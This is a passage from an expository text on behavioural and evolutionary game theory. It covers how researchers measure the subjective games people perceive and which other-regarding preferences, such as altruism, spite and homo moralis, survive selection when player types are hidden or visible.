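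Behaviour alone often doesn't show why players defect. Two Bens who defect against each other may know each other's rankings and be stuck in the worse equilibrium, they may think that most strangers defect, or each may take the other for an Ann. The Heidelberg design offers a way to separate these cases by showing both players the true rankings and letting them play again. If they already knew the rankings, the information should change nothing, and they need some way to coordinate. If they were unsure or mistaken, they now have a new reason to cooperate, but only if each also knows that the other has seen the rankings. Their earlier answers then show whether they were unsure or mistaken, because an unsure player gives probabilities close to the true frequencies, whereas a mistaken one confidently names the wrong type.

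## Measuring the game that people see

The Heidelberg experimenters could write down each pair's effective game because they had first asked everyone to rank the payments. The three main ways to find a person's payoff table are to ask the person to draw it, to infer their weights from how they divide money, and to fit a valuation formula to their choices in games.

### Asking people to draw the game

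The most direct way to measure the game a person sees is to give her an empty two-by-two table and ask her to fill in the payoffs for both sides of a conflict. If each side ranks the four outcomes without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to fill it in. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan published seven studies of such tables in 2012. In two of them, more than 70 per cent of people produced one of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Assurance and Maximizing Difference. Chicken has the same ordering of payoffs as the Snowdrift game, Assurance is also called the Stag Hunt, and in Maximizing Difference cooperation is the dominant strategy.

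When Krakovsky (2013) asked the psychologist Nir Halevy why so few games recur, he said that people assume they will do better if the other side cooperates and, unless they know otherwise, that the other side has the same priorities as they do. The same priorities make the table symmetric, which leaves 24 orderings of R, S, T and P. If every outcome in which the other side cooperates is also better than every outcome in which it competes, R and T take the top two places and S and P the bottom two, so only 2 × 2 = 4 games are possible.

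Players who value outcomes differently are often wrong to assume that others share their priorities. Ann and Ben play an asymmetric effective game, but each might draw a symmetric one by assuming that the other thinks the same way. The payoff table each player draws therefore contains that player's own payoffs and a guess at the other's.

In *Constructing Conflict Templates*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Steinmann (2026) tested whether the result depends on how researchers ask. Each of 268 participants invented a conflict in which each player had two options, then judged the four outcomes for both players. One group of 93 filled in the numbers for both players at once, as in the 2012 studies. The others judged the outcomes for one player at a time, either filling in numbers or ranking outcomes they had described in a sentence.

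Only 34 people, or 12.7 per cent, produced exactly one of the four orderings. Many had trouble with the task. Of the 172 people who filled in numbers, 85 gave the same number to two or more outcomes, against the instructions. Of the 96 who wrote sentences, 38 described the two outcomes in which the players choose differently in identical words, so they could not tell those outcomes apart when ranking them. Steinmann therefore added a looser classification that was not in the preregistration, the plan filed before the study began. Tables with ties also count under it if they have the dominant strategies and equilibria of one of the four games. By this standard 136 tables, or 50.7 per cent, matched a game: 87 Assurance, 24 Chicken, 15 Maximizing Difference and only 10 Prisoner's Dilemma.

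Steinmann compares the 50.7 per cent with a chance rate of 4 in 78, since there are 78 strategically distinct games. That chance rate is probably too low, because many different games share the same dominant strategies and equilibria. If both players' rankings are random and have no ties, both players have a dominant strategy in one game in four, and one game in eight has two pure equilibria. Up to three random tables in eight could therefore match. The 50.7 per cent is still well above three in eight, mainly because so many people drew games with two pure equilibria. Assurance and Chicken together made up 41 per cent of the tables, compared with 12.5 per cent under random rankings.

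The share is well below the 70 per cent of 2012. Steinmann suggests two reasons: the formats were new, and people imagined a conflict in general, whereas earlier participants had thought of a negotiation. The new formats are an unlikely reason, since the group that used the original format had the lowest share of the five groups, at 43 per cent.

The format affected which games people drew. People who filled in numbers one player at a time had about twice the odds of drawing a symmetric game as those who ranked sentences, and their games were more competitive. Among those who filled in numbers, 12 of the 38 who began with their own side drew Chicken, compared with 1 of the 41 who began with the other side. This difference is large, but it may be a fluke, because the order had no significant effect on Steinmann's index of how well the players' interests agree.

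A more basic limitation is that each participant invented a different conflict, so two people who drew different tables may have had different situations in mind. This weakens Steinmann's reading of the results as support for Kelley and Thibaut's idea that people transform a given matrix into an effective one. To observe a transformation, a researcher has to fix the objective payoffs first, which is easy with money in a laboratory but hard elsewhere. Halevy told Krakovsky that there is no definitive way to say which game a real conflict is.

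### Pictures in place of numbers

Fischer, Avrashi and Givon (2024), in *Subjective game structures*, doubt that untrained people can turn their hopes and fears into numbers, so they ask them to use pictures instead. They first had 83 people rate sets of images, such as jars holding different amounts of sand, on a ten-point scale from "worst result" to "best result". People agreed closely about the jars but less about photographs of cities, which the researchers dropped.

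Another 141 people then read about fictitious conflicts, such as one between two countries that each need the other's help to profit from a natural resource. Each participant took one side, described two courses of action for each party, and listed five consequences of each outcome for each party. They then chose the picture that best matched each set of consequences. The ratings from the first stage turned the pictures into payoffs.

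To test consistency, Fischer and colleagues had everyone use two sets of pictures and repeat the whole task about a week later. They then scored how closely pairs of tables agreed on features such as dominant strategies and equilibria, with a maximum score of 10. Pairs of random tables score about 5.4. Tables from the same session averaged between 8.60 and 9.28, depending on the conflict, and tables made a week apart averaged between 5.24 and 8.37. For two of the eight conflicts, one about the future of a kibbutz and one about a drug cartel, tables made a week apart agreed about as much as random tables would.

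The high scores within a session are good evidence that the two sets of pictures are interchangeable. They are weaker evidence that people have a stable view of the conflict, because participants kept the actions and consequences they had written down. A week later they wrote new ones, so a low score may mean someone's view had changed or only that she had thought of different actions. The researchers also had to leave out the 9 per cent of pairs in which judges could not match the old actions to the new ones, which may have raised the scores.

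Researchers have used both drawn games and pictures to study the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Halevy started with this conflict as a doctoral student, studying how different groups of Israeli Jews saw it. Whether people saw it as Chicken, Assurance or a Prisoner's Dilemma was related to how they voted and how religious they were. Making the need for security more salient also changed which games they thought described the conflict.

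*Subjective Game Structures* (2025) applied the picture method to 141 Israeli Jews and 86 Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank between March 2019 and February 2020. Very few tables from either group resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 72 per cent of the Israeli tables and 41 per cent of the Palestinian ones, a single outcome was best for both sides, and that outcome was nearly always mutual cooperation.

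These percentages leave out many participants because judges kept only the tables with one clearly cooperative and one clearly confrontational option for each side. That left 67 of the Israelis and 75 of the Palestinians. The averages also hide disagreement. Mutual cooperation was best for both sides in the average Palestinian table, but most individual Palestinian tables had no outcome that was best for both.

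The payoffs people attributed to the other side were also closely related to what they expected it to do. *Subjective Game Structures* calculates how likely the other side must be to make the same choice for cooperation to be the better option. Palestinians who expected Israel to be confrontational gave it payoffs that put this threshold above 90 per cent, while those who expected it to cooperate gave it payoffs that put the threshold at 15 per cent or lower. Those who expected confrontation may have done so because of the payoffs they thought Israel had, or they may have chosen payoffs to fit what they already expected.

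### Inferring weights from how people divide money

A researcher can keep the other player's behaviour from affecting the measurement by letting one person decide alone. Suppose Ben chooses either $4.50 each for himself and a stranger or $5 for himself and nothing for the stranger. He then chooses either $1 each or $5 for the stranger and nothing for himself. The first choice compares R with T in the game with R = 4.5, and the second compares P with S.

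Ann, whose weight is 0.05, keeps the $5 and then chooses $1 each. Ben, whose weight is 0.15, chooses $4.50 each and then $1 each. Cat, whose weight is 0.3, chooses $4.50 each and then gives the stranger the $5. These two choices are enough to identify Ann as an unconditional defector, Ben as a conditional cooperator and Cat as an unconditional cooperator. Their expectations about the stranger don't affect their choices, because the stranger does nothing.

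Psychologists usually measure this with a *social value orientation* test. In the version Steinmann used, people make six choices, each among nine ways of dividing money with an imaginary person, and their score is an angle that is larger the more generous they are. More generous people in Vienna drew slightly more harmonious games, but generosity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. The relationship was no longer statistically significant after Steinmann removed 25 people who had made inconsistent choices. Participants had all imagined different conflicts, so a strong relationship would have been surprising even if generosity matters a great deal.

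Division tasks miss any motive that depends on what the other person does. If Ben's weight on Ann falls because she has been spiteful, how he treats a passive stranger will not reveal it. The tasks also miss homo moralis, who asks what would happen if the other person did the same. The stranger has no choice to make, so a selfish player and one with a high κ would both keep the $5.

### Fitting a formula to play

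To estimate these motives, a researcher needs games in which both people choose. She writes a formula with unknown weights, makes an assumption about what players expect, and finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. In a *finite mixture* model, she assumes the population contains a few types and jointly estimates each type's weights and share.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used this method on van Leeuwen and Alger's data. When they allow for three types of player, two of the types would refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, one of these two would give nothing and the other would give a substantial share. A researcher who saw only the refusals would have taken the two for a single type.

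The estimates depend on what the researcher assumes about expectations. In the game with R = 4.5, a player with weight δ who thinks that the other will cooperate with probability p cooperates if

δ + 0.1p > 0.2

Her choice shows only whether this sum is above 0.2. She may have a weight of 0.19 and expect little cooperation, or a weight of 0.11 and be nearly certain of it. A researcher who assumes that everyone thinks cooperation is as likely as not will conclude that every cooperator has a weight above 0.15, and will overestimate how altruistic some optimistic players are.

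Assuming equilibrium does not solve the problem, because it requires everyone's expectations to be correct. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe instead let people act on beliefs that may be wrong. In their model, no offer is refused in equilibrium, so with correct beliefs the formula could not explain the refusals that are common in experiments.

### Different weights for different partners

The same uncertainty affects most of the evidence that people value outcomes differently with different partners. Peter Kollock found in 1998 that students in college fraternities were more willing to cooperate in an imagined Prisoner's Dilemma when the other player belonged to their own fraternity. They may care more about fellow members or just trust them more.

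A shared history can greatly increase cooperation. In the *inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, two teams each choose whether to cooperate. Cason, Lau and Mui (2019), in *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that 8 per cent of teams cooperated when they played once with no earlier contact, compared with 42 per cent after the teams had interacted successfully. An earlier version of the paper, *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes that interaction as a coordination game. When the teams could also communicate before playing, cooperation rose 700 per cent from the 8 per cent baseline, which would bring it to about two thirds.

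Cason and colleagues explain this partly by *group-contingent* preferences, in which a team's concern for another team depends on which team it is. Enough concern turns a Prisoner's Dilemma in money into a Stag Hunt. But cooperation in a Stag Hunt also requires trust, and two teams that have just coordinated successfully have a reason to trust each other. In the inequality above, raising a team's weight by 0.05 has the same effect as raising its confidence by 50 percentage points. A team with a weight of 0.12 that thought cooperation 40 per cent likely would start to cooperate if its weight rose to 0.17 or its confidence to 90 per cent. The increase from 8 to 42 per cent could therefore come from higher weights, higher confidence or both.

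A partner's group can matter more or less depending on what people have in mind. Chen, Li and colleagues (2010) reminded students at two American universities of either their ethnic identity or their school before they played. Compared with a control group, Asian students reminded of their ethnicity cooperated more within their ethnic group and discriminated more against others, while white students did not respond to the reminder. The school reminder reduced Asian students' group bias in a coordination game. Because coordination depends heavily on what players expect of each other, this last result may reflect trust more than care for the partner.

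In Vienna, people who imagined a conflict in a close relationship drew the most harmonious games. Among the larger categories of conflict, people who imagined a moral or political one drew the least harmonious games. The two groups had only 19 and 21 people, and they were different people with different conflicts in mind.

A better method is to give the same person the division task with several recipients. If Ben chooses $4.50 each with a friend but keeps $5 with a stranger, his weight is above 0.1 for the friend and below 0.1 for the stranger. Trust cannot explain the difference, because neither recipient makes a choice.

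### How common is each type?

Halevy, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Mental Models at Work*, sorted people into the four types with just two questions. To measure greed, they asked people whether they get their best outcome in a conflict when both sides cooperate or when they compete and the other side cooperates. To measure fear, they asked whether people get their worst outcome when both sides compete or when they cooperate and the other side competes.

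Of 413 American adults, 84 per cent said that mutual cooperation was best, and 47 per cent said mutual competition was worst. Therefore, between 31 and 47 per cent gave both of the unconditional cooperator's answers, and between 37 and 53 per cent gave both of the conditional cooperator's. Only 16 per cent gave the answers of either kind of defector.

An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky produced very different results. *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2014) reports that some participants learned what the other player had done in a Prisoner's Dilemma before choosing. About 15 per cent cooperated with a cooperator, and almost nobody cooperated with a defector. On these figures, around 85 per cent of people are unconditional defectors, and most of the rest are conditional cooperators. The Heidelberg rankings fall between the two, since 55 per cent of people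 consistently preferred more money for themselves.

The difference probably arises partly because people can say they prefer mutual cooperation without giving anything up. But the two questions are also about conflict in general, and many people will have thought of colleagues or relatives, whom they can't exploit without consequences later. Their answers also reflect experience. Halevy told Krakovsky about a 12-week study in which the hostility people met at work predicted their beliefs about conflict at the end, even after allowing for their beliefs at the start. Someone who says she does best by competing may therefore be describing her colleagues as much as her own preferences.

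An estimate of how common each type is, even an accurate one, applies to only one game. Suppose people's weights are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. In the game with R = 4.5, 20 per cent are unconditional defectors, 20 per cent are conditional cooperators and 60 per cent are unconditional cooperators. With R = 3, 40 per cent of the same people are unconditional defectors, 40 per cent are conditional defectors and 20 per cent are unconditional cooperators. Researchers who want to predict play in a new game should therefore estimate the distribution of weights and derive the types from it.

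### Care, trust or a mistake?

Shafir and Tversky also had people choose without knowing what the other player had done, and 37 per cent of them cooperated. Only about 15 per cent cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated, and almost none did when they knew the other had defected. This pattern is hard to explain by any fixed valuation of the outcomes, because a player who would defect in either case should also defect when she does not know which one she is in. If the people in the different conditions were alike, more than half of the 37 per cent cooperated for some reason that a payoff table cannot represent. A wish to return kindness does not explain this, since it should make people more cooperative once they know the other player has cooperated.

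Daley and Sadowski's explanation is *magical thinking*: people act as if their own choice influenced the other player's. A selfish magical thinker has the same formula as homo moralis, with α, the perceived probability that the other will do whatever she does, in place of κ. Suppose she expects players who choose independently to cooperate half the time. In the game with R = 4.5, she will cooperate if

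3.5α > 0.75(1 − α)

which means α > 0.18. The left side is what she gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, and the right side is what cooperation costs her on average if the other chooses independently. Once she has seen the other's choice, she has nothing left to influence, so she defects.

Observing more games may not distinguish this player from an altruist. In the Donation Game, where a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gets b, an altruist cooperates if δ/(1 − δ) > c/b, and a selfish magical thinker cooperates if α > c/b. An altruist with δ = 0.2 and a magical thinker with α = 0.25 therefore make the same choice in every Donation Game. The division task distinguishes them easily, because only the altruist will give up some of their own payoff to help someone who has no choice to make.

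Asking players what they expect is useful, but their answers can be misleading. Daley and Sadowski cite several experiments in which people who defected were more likely to predict that others would defect. Pessimism may have led them to defect, but magical thinking could produce the same pattern among players who agree about how other people behave. Suppose two players both think that half of people cooperate when they choose independently. One has α = 0.3, so she cooperates and puts the chance that her partner will too at 65 per cent. The other has α = 0.1, so she defects and puts the chance that her partner will cooperate at 45 per cent. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by asking both players about people in other pairs, whom they could not imagine influencing.

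Asking about similarity is a poor way to measure what people expect others to do. *Subjective Game Structures* asks people how similar the other group is to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100, and treats the answer as the probability that both sides will make the same choice. Among the Palestinians, 31 per cent answered 0. They probably meant that the two groups had nothing in common, but the measure treats them as certain that Israelis would do the opposite of whatever Palestinians did.

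Several tasks together can separate the main reasons for cooperating. People may have different reasons for cooperating in the game with R = 4.5 when both players choose at once. The table shows what people with each reason would do in three other tasks.

| Reason for cooperating | After seeing the other cooperate | After seeing the other defect | $4.50 each, or $5 for herself and nothing for a stranger |
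|---|---|---|---|
| Cares enough to cooperate with anyone | cooperates | cooperates | $4.50 each |
| Cares somewhat, and expects cooperation | cooperates | defects | $4.50 each |
| Is selfish towards strangers but returns kindness, and expects cooperation | cooperates | defects | $5 for herself |
| Is selfish, and thinks the other will choose as she does | defects | defects | $5 for herself |

A selfish player who has misread the payoffs could give almost any pattern of answers, depending on her mistake. The researcher can detect her by explaining the payoffs again and having her repeat the simultaneous game with a different partner, without telling her the first result. She will then defect, whereas a magical thinker will keep cooperating.

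## Which valuations survive selection

Players who care about others sometimes give up money or offspring for them, so it is not obvious why such players still exist. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study this, now known as the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Players choose by their subjective payoffs and reach an equilibrium of the effective game. The valuations whose holders earn more in the objective game then become more common. Older evolutionary models instead treated each individual as born to play a particular strategy. Alger and Weibull (2018) report in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that reciprocity survived in Güth and Yaari's example, where players knew one another's preferences.

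A valuation can spread because children inherit it or because people imitate those who do well. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel add in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that successful people may take part in more interactions. In each case the method assumes that behaviour adapts much faster than valuations do, so players are already in equilibrium when selection acts.

### A few Bens among Anns

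In the game with T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, Anns always defect and Bens are conditional cooperators. Suppose that a small share ε of a large population are Bens, the rest are Anns, and players meet at random. If types are visible, an Ann gets 1 from everyone. A Ben also gets 1 from an Ann, because he defects against her, but two Bens can cooperate and get 4.5 each. Bens therefore average

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 4.5 = 1 + 3.5ε

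If 1 per cent of players are Bens, they average 1.035 and the Anns average 1. This lead grows as Bens become more common. (Alger and Weibull give a similar example with R = 2 and P = 1, but print the newcomers' average as 2 − ε. It should be 1 + ε, which leads to the same conclusion.)

If types are hidden, a Ben has to treat everyone alike. At most a share ε of his opponents will cooperate, far below the half he needs, so he defects and everyone gets 1. A Cat would do worse than an Ann or a Ben, because she cooperates with Anns and gets nothing.

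Alger and Weibull call a resident valuation *evolutionarily stable* against a mutant one if residents earn strictly more in every equilibrium whenever mutants are rare enough. They call it unstable if some mutant, however rare, earns more in at least one equilibrium. Anns are therefore unstable when types are visible. When types are hidden, Anns and Bens tie, so selection favours neither.

### Hidden types favour selfish behaviour

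Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that this example is typical. They studied symmetric two-player games with finitely many strategies, played by randomly matched members of an infinite population who could have any preferences over outcomes. If types are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the objective game. A *strict* symmetric equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy, is always stable.

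The proof relies on residents being unable to respond to a mutant they cannot see and hardly ever meet. If the residents' behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of the objective game, some other strategy earns more against it, and a mutant who plays that strategy will spread. If their behaviour is a strict equilibrium, a mutant who behaves differently earns less. Alger and Weibull extend the argument to larger groups and to games with continuous strategies, and find that selfish players are stable against every type that would behave differently.

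The theorem is about behaviour, not motives. Suppose types are hidden and most of the population are Bens who cooperate. If Bens make up a share b, they average 4.5b and Anns average 1 + 4b, which is always more. At b = 0.8, Bens get 3.6 and Anns get 4.2. Anns therefore spread until only half the population are Bens. If the Bens' share falls any further, they stop cooperating, so nobody cooperates even though many people would be willing to. Everyone then gets 1, so selection no longer favours either type.

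### When like meets like

Random matching is a strong assumption, because relatives and neighbours often share traits and meet more often than strangers do. The *index of assortativity*, σ, measures this tendency as the probability that a rare mutant meets another mutant. If each child copies the valuation of one parent chosen at random, σ is 1/2 between siblings, since the sibling of a rare mutant has an even chance of copying the same parent.

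Suppose residents play x and a rare mutant plays y. The mutant's average objective payoff is

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y)

This is the formula for homo moralis, the player who asks what would happen if the other player did the same, with σ in place of the degree of morality κ. Residents with κ = σ therefore already choose the strategy that would earn a rare mutant the most, so no mutant can do better. Alger and Weibull conclude that selection favours this degree of morality when types are hidden. Under random matching, σ = 0, so the homo moralis that selection favours is selfish.

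In the game with R = 4.5, defectors can invade a population of cooperators if 5(1 − σ) + σ > 4.5, which means σ < 1/8. Cooperators can invade a population of defectors if 4.5σ > 1, which means σ > 2/9. Between these values, neither type can invade the other, so a population of either type can last.

An equal degree of altruism would not work as well. Suppose σ = 0.12 and residents value a unit of the other player's payoff at 0.12 of a unit of their own, so that δ is about 0.107. They cooperate with one another and get 4.5 each. A mutant who always defects gets 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52, so she invades. The altruists count the harm that defection does to a cooperator, but the mutant's success also depends on what happens when two defectors meet. A homo moralis with κ = 0.12 takes this into account, and so would already be defecting.

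### The secret handshake

When types are visible, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find that a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other strategy would earn players more if everyone used it. The idea behind the proof comes from Arthur Robson's 1990 model of a "secret handshake". Suppose the residents' outcome is inefficient. A mutant who is indifferent between all outcomes can copy the residents when she meets one and play the efficient strategy when she meets another mutant. The residents can see that she is different, but they care only about outcomes, and the outcome with her is the usual one, so they have no reason to change their behaviour. She earns as much as they do against residents and more against other mutants, as the Bens did among the Anns.

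An efficient outcome is certain to be stable if it is also a strict equilibrium of the objective game. Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is not such an equilibrium, although Alger and Weibull list it as stable. Whether it lasts depends on how much risk the cooperators accept. Ben cooperates with anyone who is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect. A visible mutant who is indifferent between outcomes could cooperate with him 60 per cent of the time and average 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.7, more than the 4.5 that Bens get from one another. This mutant could not exploit a player with δ = 0.1, exactly on the threshold, who would defect if there were any chance that the other player would. Selection can therefore favour conditional cooperators who are barely altruistic enough to cooperate.

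Mutants can also gain by making residents behave differently. Alger and Weibull show this in a game with the Snowdrift ordering (T = 4, R = 2, S = 0, P = −1). Two selfish players who use its mixed equilibrium each defect two thirds of the time and average 2/3. (Alger and Weibull call this efficient, but both would get 2 by cooperating.) A selfish player who meets a visible "bully", who always defects, does best to cooperate, so the bully gets 4 and the selfish player gets 0.

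Bullies spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, at which point both types earn an average payoff of only 2/13. Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that such a mixture can be stable if the only possible types are selfish players and players committed to one strategy. The outcome is far from efficient, so by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's theorem it could not last if every preference over outcomes were possible.

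### Why a little distortion usually pays

Ann behaves the same way whether her weight is 0.05 or 0.06, because neither is near a threshold. In games where players choose an amount, such as how hard to fish, a small change in valuation usually changes behaviour a little. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, in almost all such games, some amount of almost any kind of distortion benefits a player whose opponent is selfish and can see the distortion. The distortion could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. Selection therefore does not lead to a population of purely selfish players.

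Giving a selfish player a slight distortion changes her objective payoff in two ways:

change in payoff = (effect of her action × change in her action) + (effect of the opponent's action × change in the opponent's action)

A very small distortion in a selfish player's preferences can affect her material payoff through her own action and through her opponent's response. The effect through her own action is zero, because she has already chosen the action that maximises her payoff. The effect through her opponent's response is usually not zero, because his action also affects her payoff. In that case, either a little altruism or a little spite will shift his action in her favour.

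An example in Alger (2022), *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, shows the size of these effects. Two people fish in the same lake. If one makes an effort of x and the other y, the first gets (10 − y/2)x − x². Two selfish people each make an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose one of them is slightly spiteful and puts a weight of −0.1 on the other's payoff and 1 on her own. Her effort rises to 4.11. If the other person did not respond, her payoff would fall by 0.011. But he cuts his effort to 3.97, because each unit of effort now brings him less, and this raises her payoff by 0.054. Against a selfish opponent, she does best with a weight of about −0.27, which earns her 16.07. Alger uses a weight of −0.5, at which the spiteful person gets 16.02 and the selfish one gets 14.98.

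Spite is an advantage here because the two people's efforts are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that more effort by one makes effort less worthwhile for the other. If each person's effort instead makes the other's more worthwhile, the efforts are *strategic complements*, and altruism is an advantage because working harder encourages the other person to do the same. For example, if the payoff is (10 + y/2)x − x², so that the other's effort adds to the return to one's own, the stable weight is 1/3, compared with −0.2 in the original game. Both weights follow from the formula k/(2 − k), where k is the effect of the other's effort on the return to one's own.

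| Effect of the other's effort (k) | Stable weight on the other's payoff | Payoff of each if both are selfish | Payoff of each at the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | −0.2 | 16 | 15.63 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 44.44 | 46.88 |

In the first row, selection makes everyone poorer. Neither stable outcome is efficient, since everyone would benefit from less fishing in the first case or more in the second. This does not contradict Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, because the formula compares only players with different fixed weights, who could not use a secret handshake.

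### When players can discriminate

In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, residents care only about outcomes, so they cannot punish outsiders for being outsiders. Herold and Kuzmics also allow discriminating preferences, and find that almost any symmetric outcome can be stable if players nearly always recognise one another's types. The outcome only has to give each player more than the *minmax* payoff, which is the most a player can be sure of getting whatever the opponent does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this is P, because a player can always defect.

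In the game with R = 4.5, clan members who cooperate with one another only 10 per cent of the time average 1.305, far below the 4.5 they would get by always cooperating. They want to minimise an outsider's payoff, so they defect against her, and she gets at most 1 whatever her valuation. Even outsiders who always cooperate with one another do worse than the clan unless they make up at least 8 per cent of the population, so a few of them cannot invade.

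Herold and Kuzmics give clan members Snowdrift-like preferences towards one another. They choose the subjective payoffs so that the mix required within the clan is the only symmetric equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, members only need to know who belongs to the clan, not which type each outsider is.

Players who do not discriminate face a slower danger. In a population of visible Bens, everyone cooperates and gets 4.5, including any Cats, so Cats can become more common by chance. An Ann gets 5 from each Cat and 1 from each Ben, so once Cats exceed 7/8 of the population, she averages more than 4.5 and can invade. Herold and Kuzmics use a similar argument for every game in which someone can earn more than the efficient payoff by taking advantage of others. In their argument, the residents gradually give way to players who behave the same way but would let some type that does not exist yet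 take advantage of them. When that type arrives, it exploits them.

Each of these theorems gives a different answer because it makes different assumptions about what players can see and which valuations are possible.

| Types | Possible valuations | What can be stable |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, random matching | any preferences over outcomes | Nash equilibria of the objective game |
| Hidden, assortative matching | any continuous preferences over strategies | homo moralis with κ = σ |
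| Visible | different fixed weights, as in the fishing game | spite or altruism, depending on the game |
| Visible | any preferences over outcomes | efficient outcomes only |
| Visible | discriminating preferences too | almost any symmetric outcome above the minmax payoff |

Herold and Kuzmics acknowledge that, with discriminating preferences, the method hardly predicts behaviour at all. They suggest that separate societies may therefore play the same game in very different ways. They also argue that theorists have no good reason to exclude the clannish types, which are simple and resemble a common human failing. A theorist who wants a sharper prediction has to explain why such players would not appear.

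### Choosing a valuation for advantage

A player could also choose a valuation because of how others will respond to it. Eyal Winter and colleagues call an outcome a *mental equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium for some pair of valuations and neither player could raise her objective payoff by adopting a different valuation.

Suppose two people who want only money choose whether to be an Ann, a Ben or a Cat. They see each other's choice, then play the game with R = 4.5 using pure strategies, and two Bens cooperate.

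If both choose to be Bens, they get 4.5 each. Neither can gain by changing, because a Cat would also get 4.5 from a Ben, and an Ann would get only 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between people who began with no interest in each other. Tóbiás (2023) studies altruism that people choose for their own advantage, calling it *rational altruism*. Being a Cat is not worthwhile in equilibrium, because the other person would then rather be an Ann and get 5.

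Two players who both choose to be Anns are also in equilibrium, although selection would not preserve a population of Anns if types were visible. A player who becomes a Ben alone gains nothing against an Ann, but Bens can invade a population of Anns because they sometimes meet each other. In the fishing game, two people who choose their own weights would settle on −0.2, the same value that selection produces.

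A chosen valuation helps only if the player cannot drop it afterwards, because a person who wants only money would rather defect once her opponent has decided to cooperate. One solution is to hire someone else to play. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem also covers this case, so in almost all the games they study, a player gains by hiring a representative whose preferences differ from her own, if the opponent can see the representative's preferences.

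### The cost of complicated players

The theorems assume that players can be as sophisticated as they like without penalty. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds a penalty for sophistication in games like the fishing example. Some players put a weight on the other player's payoff and work out a best reply to each opponent, while others always take the same action.

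When everyone has the stable weight and works out best replies, a player who simply always takes the action they choose gets the same payoff. Neither kind of player drives out the other if working out best replies doesn't reduce a player's payoff. If it does, the player who always takes the same action does strictly better. The only stable strategy is then to play the selfish equilibrium action every time, so in a single game even a tiny reduction removes the advantage of caring about others.

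The result can reverse when people play several games. A player with fixed actions has to learn one for each game, whereas a single weight can guide behaviour in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalise players for each number they have to carry, and add a small penalty for working out best replies. In simulations with two games, players with a weight took over once the penalty per number was high enough. In one comparison, where one game had strategic substitutes and the other had equally strong strategic complements, a penalty of 0.0015 was enough. That is less than 1 per cent of the selfish equilibrium payoff in either game, but 150 times the penalty for working out best replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a new rule for every situation could really be much more demanding than working out best replies.

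Complexity costs also hinder the secret handshake, because a mutant needs a more complex strategy to treat residents and fellow mutants differently. She therefore earns slightly less than a resident does against residents, who are almost the only players she meets when mutants are rare. Suppose being a Ben costs 0.01 more than being an Ann. If Bens make up a share ε of the population, they gain 3.5ε on average from meeting each other, so they fall behind when ε is below about 0.3 per cent. The cost is enough to stop a single mutant, but a small group that arrives together might still spread.

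Telling insiders from outsiders would also lower each member's payoff in the clan from the previous example. If it lowered that payoff by more than about 0.3, a simple defector who gets 1 from everyone would do better. DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar point about strategies that punish anyone who fails to punish others. Penalties for complexity may therefore rule out many of the outcomes Herold and Kuzmics allow, especially those only slightly better than the minmax payoff.

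### Can players trust what they see?

When preferences are visible, some players imitate them. An Ann who looks like a Ben gets 5 from a real Ben, who gets 0. When apparent Bens meet each other and a share m of them are fakes, the fakes average 5 − 4m and the real Bens average 4.5(1 − m). The fakes do better whatever m is, so they spread until they make up half of all apparent Bens. If their share rises above that, real Bens stop cooperating and looking like a Ben no longer helps.

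Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, trace the history of the objection that signals can be mimicked. Robert Frank recognised it in 1987 when he argued that a conscience can serve as a commitment. In 2011, Robson and Larry Samuelson sharpened it by arguing that any successful signal will attract mimics and lose its meaning, perhaps in an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics.

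One reply is that faking a good signal lowers the faker's payoff. The first fake Ben earns 0.5 more than a real one, so a disguise that takes 0.6 off his payoff leaves him worse off than a real Ben while fakes are rare. (He would be better off if fakes already made up more than a fifth of apparent Bens.) In a 2014 model by Ed Hopkins, altruistic behaviour is itself the costly signal, and it attracts better partners. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that the stable outcomes in that model depend on whether the cost of being clever is high enough compared with its benefits.

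Imperfect signals can also be useful. In a version of the fishing game by Heifetz and colleagues, each person may overestimate or underestimate the return to effort, and the other sees this bias with some random error. Selection still favours overconfidence. With the numbers used above, people come to act as if the 10 in the payoff formula were about 10.5. This is one example, not a general theorem, because most games with noisy signals have too many equilibria for the method to give a clear answer.

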